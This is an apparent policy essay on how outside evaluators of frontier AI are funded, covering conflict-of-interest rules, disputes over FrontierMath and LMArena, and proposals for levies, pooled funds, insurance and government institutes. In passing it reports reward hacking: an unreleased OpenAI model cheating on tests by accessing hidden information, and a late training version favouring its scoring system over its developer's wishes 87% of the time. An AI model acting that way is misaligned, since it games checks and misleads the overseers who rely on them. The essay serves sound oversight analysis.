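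The signatories would let evaluators accept fees, but they ask for limits on what comes with the fee. One is that a developer shouldn't own or govern the organisation that examines it. This is the easiest rule to check, though people could disagree about how large a stake counts as ownership. It also doesn't cover offers to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing an offer of that size shows some independence, but a company still hoping for one would be in a very awkward position as an examiner.

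Evaluators also shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, where "other" exempts the fee for the evaluation. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like a plain breach of this condition, unless "significant" means something unusual. The letter has no legal force and Anthropic didn't promise to follow it, so a breach has no consequences. If the condition were binding, it would exclude most of the big consulting firms, because nearly all of them sell AI to their clients. That would remove much of the scale that makes direct payment attractive. Meeting the condition at that scale would require large firms that do nothing but evaluate, and these don't exist yet.

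The signatories rule out "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on the findings, while OpenAI's promise covers only payment. A job offer or a promise of early access to the next model would count as a reward. But neither the signatories' rule nor OpenAI's promise can stop a developer from letting a critical evaluator's contract expire.

The signatories saw this problem and asked for funding mechanisms that leave evaluators confident of their income even after unflattering findings, along with protection from retaliatory lawsuits. It is hard to see how a developer could provide that confidence while it remains free to choose its evaluators. It could provide some of it by signing a contract for several years, paying a fixed fee in advance, and letting an outside arbitrator decide whether it may end the contract early. The evaluator would then have little to fear in its first year,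 but by the last year it would be thinking about renewal again.

Editorial control is the safeguard the two sides of the funding debate agree on most. The signatories want evaluators to keep full control of their reports, allowing only temporary redactions for listed reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Refusing a fee doesn't guarantee that control. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and still gave Anthropic the chance to review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

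The letter also calls for developers to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This might do more to keep paid evaluators honest than any clause about money, because a lenient report looks odd beside a strict one on the same subject. But it only works if the evaluators' subjects overlap. OpenAI's four assessors mostly answer different questions, so a reader who doubted one would have trouble checking its findings against the other three.

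### The loopholes in AEF-1

AEF-1, which the letter cites as an example, turns some of these ideas into a checklist. It requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For other potential conflicts of interest, it mostly requires only that the evaluator disclosed them.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the whole arrangement, published two essays on this in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) goes through the standard's rules. He complains that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest and runs to about 19 pages, while the medical journals' policy takes about one. Several of the gaps he found are real, though his complaint about length is weak.

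The clearest gap is in the checklist's question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while they work on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic that recorded "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source is the assessment's own page of disclosures, so METR seems to have reported the talks without the checklist requiring it. The journal *PNAS* treats any interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

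Even if the field is tiny and nearly everyone qualified has worked for a developer, that would be a good reason not to ban former employees for four years, but not a reason to skip disclosure, which is what *PNAS* uses the 48 months for. The Forum could close this gap by changing a line or two. OpenAI's own protocols for embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so the developer being examined has considered timing too.

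AEF-1 also forbids control by the company under examination but not by its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that examines Anthropic, and the evaluator would then have a reason to be too harsh. It would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held, but could still do the work. The nearest real case is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI made it an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

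He suggests a model from medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy this at little expense. Someone with a stake in a rival developer could help design the tests, where their knowledge is useful, but take no part in writing the conclusions.

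His other criticisms are harder to fix with a rule. He argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited to examine the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. A checklist can cover contracts and shares, but it can do little about that incentive. He also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose, which is at least partly fixable. Epoch AI publishes its larger donations, including a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and discloses that it invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A standard could require evaluators to publish this much, and to ask any donor who supplies a large part of their budget what it owns.

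The point about donors comes from Bak-Coleman's earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), in which he traced connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, the charities they fund and the Forum's members. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid, through a charity, for the groups that inspect oil companies. If anything, this criticism strengthens the case for direct payment, because it applies most strongly to evaluators that refuse fees and live on donations, and a fee is at least visible.

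Bak-Coleman expected people to answer that the investors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees had sold theirs. Instead, he reports, people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted the second essay. The Forum could fairly say that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, as its full title makes clear, and that the letter calls for "far more work". That defends it against the charge of bad faith but doesn't fill the gaps. Bak-Coleman also quotes a better test from METR's own policy, under which staff should write down their conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This covers job talks, siblings with shares and most other conflicts that a checklist would miss. However, the evaluator has to guess what the outsider would think, and people are usually generous when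 they judge themselves.

### FrontierMath and LMArena

Two disputes from 2025 show how these safeguards might perform. In each, a commercial relationship damaged trust in a test, even though no one paid for a particular result.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly unpublished, so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch acknowledged only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing the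 partnership until around the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the gap between this and OpenAI's reported score, such as a difference in computing power or in the set of problems used. These may be correct, but readers who had just learned about the secret funding had less reason to accept them.

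Disclosure failed because of a confidentiality term in a contract. A ban on contingent pay would have made no difference, since nobody alleged that OpenAI paid for a score, and neither would editorial control over the results. It is therefore worrying that OpenAI's contract excerpts from November 2025, ten months after the row, still treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish the terms of their work, which would address this directly.

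Epoch responded by adding safeguards while continuing to take developers' money. Its client list still includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its 2026 work for OpenAI includes an audit of FrontierMath's data. It now promises to disclose every research sponsorship and data access agreement with industry, asks before each project whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and aims to charge at least what industry consultants would. The client list omits some engagements under $30,000, which seems a reasonable cut-off. A supporter of direct payment could call this the right outcome, since the relationship continues and everyone can see it.

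LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and developers like to quote the resulting ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues alleged that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the same ranking, so they also had an interest in the dispute.

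Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of typically 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the developer has found the one that people like most.

LMArena's answer relied on that second possibility. It said that testing before release helps developers learn which version people prefer, that its policy was public and open to every developer, and that a company that submits more models than its rivals isn't receiving unfair treatment. It also disputed some of the paper's figures. The fairness argument is partly reasonable, but equal permission to test privately is more useful to a company that can afford to build 27 versions. The argument also leaves out readers, who see one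 score and don't know how many others the company discarded.

LMArena became a company in 2025 and later began selling evaluation services to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep its largest users happy. A clause banning payments that depend on scores would not have stopped developers from testing multiple versions of a model, because no payment depended on a score. Publishing the number of versions tested next to each score would have taken almost no effort, and readers could have taken it into account.

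## Refusing developers' money

If an evaluator takes no money from a developer, the developer can't put financial pressure on it by dropping it. This is roughly why METR and AVERI take no cash from the companies they examine. According to METR's *Why donate?*, support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy", and independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research. Brundage worries about a whole field taking developers' money without much thought. MINT Research reports that, on funding, he is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards the examined companies' money and weak standards. He cites financial auditing as a warning.

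METR acknowledged in an old fundraising appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave its free access to models as an example.

### What METR and AVERI accept

| | METR's earlier rule | METR's current rule | AVERI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI developers | None for running evaluations | None | None |
| Gifts from developers' senior staff | No | No | No |
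| Gifts from developers' other staff | Yes, up to just under half of its funding | No | Yes |
| Free tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR now refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. "At the direction of" presumably covers an employee who asks a charity to send the money for them. The rule doesn't mention former employees or investors. The European AI Office pays METR under a contract to advise on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. It judges conflicts by the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman quoted.

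AVERI accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. When it launched in January 2026, Brundage said no donor supplied a majority of its funding.

The main difference is over gifts from ordinary employees, where AVERI's rule looks much like the one METR abandoned. Brundage defended these gifts by saying that the donors "know where the bodies are buried", The Decoder reported. Someone who works at OpenAI and gives money to an auditing institute probably wants OpenAI to face more scrutiny, and the company can't easily tell them to stop. But many such employees own shares in their employer, and many small gifts from one company's staff could add up to an amount the recipient would hate to lose. METR's stricter rule seems right for an organisation that judges particular companies, and METR can easily do without the gifts now that it has $71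 million in commitments. AVERI had raised only about $7.5 million, so a ban would hurt it more, and it has less need of one because it mostly designs audits.

### What a fee could change

Payment could unintentionally bias an evaluator, because evaluation involves many judgement calls. According to Business Standard, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information. An evaluator could describe that as a flaw in the tests, an undesirable tendency in the model or an early sign of something worse. Someone who likes the client, and whose salary the client pays, might choose the mildest description and honestly believe it. Refusing the fee removes one source of this bias, but friendship can also cause it. NPR reports that METR has worked out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved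 in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

Refusing developers' money does more to reduce the fear of losing the next contract. If a developer takes offence at METR's report, METR may not be invited to examine the next model, but it can still pay its staff. Being shut out matters, since experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It could eventually reduce METR's funding too, because donors may lose interest in an evaluator that no company will let in. Still, the threat of being shut out is weaker and slower to take effect than the threat of a cancelled contract.

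A client can also steer an evaluator by deciding what to pay for. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which does charge fees, argued that outsiders should examine how a model develops during training, and considered selling this to developers as help with debugging. According to MINT Research, Apollo was sceptical of selling it this way, because developers already look for the failures that bother them, and their own engineers are best placed to find those. Developers have the least reason to pay for a search where an outsider is most useful.

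Donor funding allowed METR to run a randomised trial, which found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. Companies that sell those tools would have had little reason to commission it. By contrast, Curi notes that some of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models, for instance by showing how well they do on coding and mathematics. The best argument for refusing developers' money seems to be that even a contract protecting what an evaluator writes can't make a client order a study it doesn't want.

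Finally, taking a fee can make the public distrust an evaluator even if its work is flawless. Readers usually can't check an evaluation, so they judge the evaluator by its ties. Refusing developers' money has helped METR less than one might expect. The scramble over embedded evaluators showed that officials can distrust evaluators that take no cash. Critics have also singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, and an Anthropic employee's recent move to METR added to the suspicion. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small. That is reasonable, but it implies that money was only part of what made people suspicious.

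It is hard to tell whether unpaid evaluators write harsher reports. METR publishes embarrassing findings, but so does Apollo. In July 2026, Apollo published tests of an OpenAI model at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version chose what its scoring system favored over what its developer wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Neither example settles much, because outsiders cannot count the findings that an evaluator softened or never looked for.

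Refusing cash doesn't guarantee freedom to publish. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2022 and 2023, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal its findings. METR later said nobody should regard these tests as audits.

### How much are free tokens worth?

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash, since they are the main thing AI companies sell. He guesses that METR could make "many millions of dollars" by reselling the free tokens it receives, though he is sure it never would.

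If METR won't resell the donated tokens, their value should be measured by how much METR would have to spend if the gifts stopped, not by their resale price. METR calls the tokens "significant" but gives no figure. The closest comparison is a $600,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made to Epoch AI in July 2026 for its compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Epoch also tests models, so this is roughly what one research group needs when a foundation pays for its compute.

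METR probably uses more, because it sets AI agents tasks that run for hours. Suppose it uses ten times as much, or $6 million a year. If donors spread METR's $71 million over three years, it would have about $24 million a year, and replacing the free tokens would cost a quarter of that. This would hurt, but METR would survive. If METR uses only as much as Epoch, replacing them would cost less than 3% of its yearly money. Gyges is right that free tokens are a form of payment, but the payment is probably modest compared with what METR raises elsewhere.

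However, METR uses the tokens for two different purposes. Some let it test a developer's model, including models that aren't for sale. Losing these would end the evaluation, and no donor could replace them. Others support METR's general research and engineering, and several companies have given it free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. This ongoing free access creates a conflict of interest that access for testing does not.

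METR could pay the normal price for its everyday use of AI models and accept free tokens only for testing. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company it evaluates, and an organisation whose engineers rely on free models from Anthropic is at least somewhat operationally dependent on it. But if METR paid, its donors' money would go to the AI companies, which might annoy the donors.

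Evaluators mostly reply that they disclose the arrangement. AVERI can add that it has six suppliers, several of them competitors, so none could cripple it by withdrawing. METR's *Featured Research* also names several suppliers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It would be more useful to publish the value of the tokens each year, by company and by purpose.

### Donors who own AI shares

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies may still receive it from people who got rich, or hope to get rich, by investing in them. Bak-Coleman compared this arrangement to oil investors funding the inspectors of oil companies. He adds that staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators, and he doubts that passing the money through a nonprofit removes the influence. He says he isn't accusing individuals, but asks whether the public can be expected to trust such an arrangement.

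Some of the links are easy to confirm. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI and is on AVERI's own list of donors. Its main funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

The link to METR is less clear. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits that he can't prove it. METR's list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". If Gyges is right and the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total. METR also takes money from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy, and its list doesn't show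 who contributed to them. An AI company employee could presumably give to such a fund without breaking METR's rule, as long as they didn't direct the money to METR.

An evaluator has much less financial reason to be lenient when its funder owns shares in a developer than when the developer pays it a fee. Suppose the same hypothetical nonprofit gets its whole budget of $4 million a year from one foundation with a fifth of its wealth in Anthropic shares. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the foundation would lose 1% of its wealth. If the foundation then cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $40,000. Even if the foundation had four fifths of its wealth in Anthropic, the evaluator would lose $160,000, compared with the $600,000 that the paid evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose from a harsh report. Most reports also won't affect a company's value at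 all.

This doesn't answer the whole objection. The same foundation gains if customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, so its shares could give it a reason to be harsh on OpenAI as well as gentle on Anthropic. Donors also steer research, as clients do. According to Bak-Coleman, much of the Forum's membership grew on effective altruist money aimed mainly at existential risks. Someone who thinks discriminatory hiring software is a bigger problem than rogue agents may find that nobody is paying to test for discrimination.

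Donors can have interests in policy too. AVERI's donors include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage said he expects insurers to push for audits. Neither donor has an obvious reason to want AVERI to go easy on Google, but both might well want it to conclude that the world needs more audits. Readers should probably be more cautious about AVERI's policy advice than about its test results.

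Evaluators reply that their donors are varied, and they publish the donors' names. This helps, but it helps less if many of the donors have similar investments and opinions. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. He means it as a taunt, but it is a good idea, and METR could easily afford it.

### Staff, salaries and who gets the bill

Refusing developers' money could also leave evaluators too small to do the job. Gyges points out that Anthropic has thousands of employees, and he doubts that METR could even keep a record of what they are doing.

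METR says it lacks people rather than money, and its hiring partly supports this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors with helping it to hire researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. If METR placed six people, as it has at Anthropic, inside each of the five developers that signed the White House accord, it would need 30 people. At its highest advertised salary of $503,000, they would cost about $15 million a year, so its $71 million could pay them for more than four years. But 30 people is most of its staff, including those who do research, policy and administration, and a fee from Anthropic wouldn't fix that shortage.

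AVERI is in a different position. Brundage wrote at its launch that it could hire more people if it received more donations. Most evaluators probably resemble AVERI more than METR. A rule against taking developers' money would favour the few organisations that rich donors already admire, and the rest would shrink or close. Donations also could not plausibly cover every audit that the Illinois law will require from 2028, so the companies are the obvious candidates to pay the auditors.

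METR's refusal also raises a question of fairness. If developers owe the money, foundations are paying a bill that belongs to Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI gives this reason for charging developers. METR could reply that its donors are paying for something a developer's money can't buy, a report from an evaluator the developer doesn't pay. That seems a good use of charity for a few evaluators whose word the public relies on, but it would be an odd way to fund routine inspections of some of the richest companies in the world.

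### Watchdogs

These drawbacks of refusal are much smaller for a watchdog. It doesn't need a developer's unreleased models or internal documents, and it can buy access to the public models like any other customer. It can also usually manage with fewer machine learning experts, so it competes less directly with developers for staff.

A watchdog also has less justification for accepting developers' money. A developer that pays an evaluator gets a service that the public may need as well. A watchdog does no work for the developer, so it is hard to see what a payment would buy other than goodwill. Henry Papadatos, who runs the watchdog SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' safety measures were good but rested only on "their goodwill", which he didn't think was enough. His criticism would be less credible if one of those companies paid his salary.

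The damage would also be harder to detect in a watchdog's work. An evaluator's report has a subject and a method, so another evaluator can sometimes repeat the test, but a watchdog chooses its own targets, and readers can't see which ones it decided not to write about.

This makes donors with AI shares a more serious problem for watchdogs than for evaluators. If a campaign group's largest donor owns a large stake in Anthropic, and the group spends most of the year attacking OpenAI, the public would get a distorted picture even if all the criticisms were accurate. Gifts from AI company employees, which Encode accepts, raise a milder version of the same worry. A watchdog that takes either kind of money should say so when it criticises the donor's competitors, not just on a funding page that few people will read.

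## Levies, pooled funds and insurers: paying without choosing the examiner

If developers paid into a shared fund and evaluators were assigned to them, the companies that create the risk would still pay for evaluation but could not choose their examiner. Evaluators wouldn't need wealthy donors, and they could annoy a developer without losing their next job.

The hypothetical evaluator with the $2 million contract stood to lose $600,000 in expected income by writing a harsh report. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, the evaluator can irritate the developer without losing income, provided that whoever assigns the work isn't irritated too.

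Most of this benefit comes from having a neutral body assign the examiner. If developers paid into a common fund but each still picked its examiner from an approved list, evaluators would still compete for the developers' favour. If a neutral body made the choice, it would matter much less whether the fee came from a fund or straight from the developer. The best-known trial of the idea, with auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat, India, changed both who picked the auditor and where the fee came from, so its results don't separate the two effects. A fund is still useful because it can pay for work that no single developer would order, such as the examinations of training runs that Apollo doubts it can sell, or a comparison of safeguards at five companies. It can also pay to examine a start-up that has built a dangerous model and can't afford the bill.

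### Four proposals

The most complete design appeared on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Developers that opt in would pay a fee. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, assign them to developers, and use the fees to support auditors, including new entrants. The proposal is modeled partly on car crash tests and on the financial audits of public companies, which in the United States are overseen by a regulator funded by a levy.

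Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they expect two Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by government. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of judges deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They want Congress to make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. Their worry is reasonable, but it applies to their own clearinghouse too, because a White House that could pressure a government inspector could also pressure the federal body that decides who audits xAI and Anthropic.

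Koivula and Tlaie's proposed AI Assessment Fund wouldn't need a law. It is inspired by the German boiler industry, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after an explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865. That association grew into the TÜV organisations that now certify cars and medical devices. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money. Each company would then pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and donors could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement might also ease antitrust regulators' concerns about rivals pooling money.

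The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. It would admit only those with good security and a record of finding flaws, and rotate them after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate against an assessor. It is hard to see what sanction a voluntary fund could impose, since expelling a company would save it money. The boiler owners also had a better reason to stay, since an explosion would destroy their own factories, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on strangers.

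Brundage's rule that "auditees can pay but not select" requires less administration than either of these. The developer would still pay its auditor, but someone else would choose the auditor, and the rule doesn't specify who. About seven months earlier, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) listed several possible payers, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies and business customers in regulated sectors. They thought even a small levy could fund a substantial expansion of auditing, but they recommended none of these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They did recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. That body could also assign auditors, though this would be a different job from overseeing them.

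In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposed laws for companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law passing, these companies would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator regularly. Government would fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depended on a particular developer. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign the highly rated ones to developers at random.

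Under this plan, developers must engage an evaluator and "could" be randomly assigned one, particularly in high-stakes cases. If Congress enacted only the mandatory parts, developers would be legally required to hire and pay evaluators directly. Still, companies rarely suggest giving up their choice of examiner. Anthropic repeated the funding half of the idea when it hired Accenture in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

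| Proposal | Who pays | How much | Who holds the money | Who chooses the examiner | Who decides which examiners qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Developers that opt in | A fee | Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Leading AI companies, plus donors | 0.05% of AI capital spending | Independent nonprofit | The fund | The fund, later accreditation bodies |
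| Brundage's rule | The audited developer | Presumably the cost of its audit | Nobody, since the developer pays the auditor | Anyone but the developer | An "auditor of auditors" |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers through a common fund, or taxpayers | No rate | An industry fund or the government | The developer, or an agency in high-stakes cases | A government agency |

### What a small levy would raise

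Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The figures are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. Because both companies are growing fast, a levy based on last year's accounts would raise much less than one based on these figures.

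A levy of 0.1% on these figures would raise $135 million a year, $70 million from OpenAI and $65 million from Anthropic. That is about ten times what METR received in contributions in 2024, and about one and a half times the £66 million a year (roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) that Brundage and colleagues give for the UK AI Security Institute. At METR's highest advertised salary, it would pay about 270 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on examining frontier AI, so the levy could pay the salaries of much of the field. The fund would have trouble spending the money well in its first year, and would probably do better to start by training people.

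If the scheme were voluntary and OpenAI left, income would fall to $65 million. To keep collecting $135 million from Anthropic alone, the fund would have to raise its rate to about 0.21%, which would give Anthropic a reason to leave too. If Anthropic left first, OpenAI would face a rate of about 0.19%. A fund in this position resembles an evaluator with two large clients. Its managers would know that a very harsh report could cost them half their budget, even if neither company ever mentioned it.

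A reserve would help. If the fund spent only $100 million a year, it would save $70 million in two years, enough to cover the gap for about two more years if either company left. Adding other developers would also help, but the fund would still depend most on the companies with the most revenue. Only a law removes the threat of a company leaving, because companies can't opt out of a law. Illinois already defines which developers are large enough to need an audit, and a legislature could attach a levy to the same definition.

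What a levy is charged on matters almost as much as its rate. Under Koivula and Tlaie's capital spending base, a developer that built its own data centres would pay much more than an equally risky one that rented computers from a cloud company, since rent isn't capital spending. Revenue can also be a poor measure of risk, because a company that gives away a powerful model may earn almost nothing from it. Research spending, which Anthropic uses as one of its two tests for coverage, probably tracks risk more closely, although companies have some freedom in what they count as research.

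### Who runs the fund, and who turns up

Preventing developers from choosing their examiners does little good if developers run the body that chooses. The AI Evaluator Forum says developers should not own or govern their examiners. It wrote that condition for evaluators, but it would make just as much sense for a fund. Koivula and Tlaie allow industry "input", but a developer majority on the board would be hard to describe as input.

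Even a compromised fund might be better than direct payment. If developers on the fund's board cut the hypothetical evaluator's chance of another assignment from 90% to 80% after a harsh report, the evaluator would lose $200,000 in expected income, a third of the earlier figure. But a fund that pays for all of an evaluator's work can hurt it more than a single client can. If the evaluator worked for the fund at three developers, for a total of $6 million, that ten-point fall would cost it $600,000, matching the earlier figure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a related concern when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of entities controlling oversight, The Straits Times reported. Evaluators would be safer with two funds, or with some donor money kept outside the fund.

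Keeping current developer staff off the board is easy, but finding people with no ties is much harder. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, ran the AI programme at the donor fund Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, one of the organisations whose independence Bak-Coleman questions. Someone like that would understand the work very well and have friends on every side of it. A board could include such people as advisers and give the votes to people from other fields, such as aviation safety or consumer protection. They would know less about AI, but the board's job would be to run a fair process, not to judge the models.

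Developers can also fairly object that assignment could send them evaluators with the wrong skills. SecureBio, for instance, is not an obvious choice to test the monitoring of a large training run. A lottery among all accredited evaluators would often produce a bad match. The fund could draw lots within each specialism, but a specialism may contain only two or three qualified groups, which would make the draw fairly predictable. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the range of skills, and a fund could arrange these more easily than a developer could.

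Rotating evaluators makes the shortage of them worse. METR's six people at Anthropic will spend months learning how the company's internal systems work, and a replacement would have to start again. That loss would be small in a field with hundreds of auditing firms, but with so few evaluators it might be sensible to fix the term at several years and forbid the developer to shorten it.

Assignment also removes price competition, because a developer that must accept an auditor can't look for a cheaper one. The fund would therefore have to set rates, and evaluators would lobby for high ones. This seems tolerable when the whole levy is a tenth of a percent of revenue.

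### Making insurers pay

An alternative published by AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law and AI would legally require developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom the developer harms. The insurer would assess the developer before setting a price, and would have to cover the losses from its own capital if it underestimated the danger.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover, and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year. If a flattering assessment put the chance at 1%, the insurer would underprice the policy by $10 million a year, so it would gladly spend $2 million on an honest assessment. A licensed verifier that made the same mistake would lose nothing, and the developer might well hire it again. Developers could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose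 money by being lenient, while a lenient verifier would gain customers. Insurance therefore addresses the problem of the friendly examiner better than any contract clause.

Brundage and colleagues also think it would be natural for insurers to pay auditors, for the same reason. Some of this might happen without a law. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage, who said that "insurance moves fast," expects insurers to demand independent evaluations before covering businesses that rely heavily on AI, and large customers to make audits a condition of purchase.

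The main weakness is that an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy. If both exceed that limit, a disaster that does $1 billion of damage and one that does $1 trillion cost the insurer the same amount, so it has no financial reason to find out which is more likely. It also has little reason to worry about very rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and the managers who ignored it will probably have retired by then. Koivula and Tlaie like the idea of cheaper premiums for developers that accept assessments, but they concede that AI risks may be too systemic and global for this to work as it does with cars, and they also want strong liability laws.

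Insurers may also refuse to sell. Some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly "one way or the other". If nobody sells the cover, a law making it compulsory becomes a ban unless the state provides the insurance. Taxpayers would then bear the loss if the assessment were wrong, which defeats the purpose of putting private insurers' money at risk.

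Compulsory insurance also conflicts with some of the laws that promote private verifiers. An insurer loses money only on harms that someone can sue over, so a law like SB 813, which would shield certified developers from such lawsuits, would remove the loss that was supposed to keep the insurer honest. Anthropic's framework fits better with insurance because, under it, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability.

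Insurance would move the conflicts of interest without ending them. Bak-Coleman identifies Rajiv Dattani as a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists him under the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer among AVERI's donors. This tie is less troubling than a similar one to OpenAI, because an insurer mostly wants accurate assessments, but readers would need to know about it if the insurer started choosing evaluators. An evaluator working for an insurer would also report to the insurer, so the public might see the premium but not the evaluator's report.

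Insurance therefore seems best suited to harms like the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim and limited damage. A developer that had to insure against such events would pay a higher premium after the first one, and its insurer would want to know how well it contained its agents. Somebody else would have to pay for examining the risk of losing control over a very capable model.

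### A government institute

A tax-funded institute has no client to please and nothing to sell. In January 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government bodies as an example of deeper access than most evaluators get. Governments can also use classified knowledge of weapons in their tests, which no private group could do alone. Anthropic writes that a government agency would ideally be able to do the independent evaluator's whole job, and could eventually replace private evaluators altogether.

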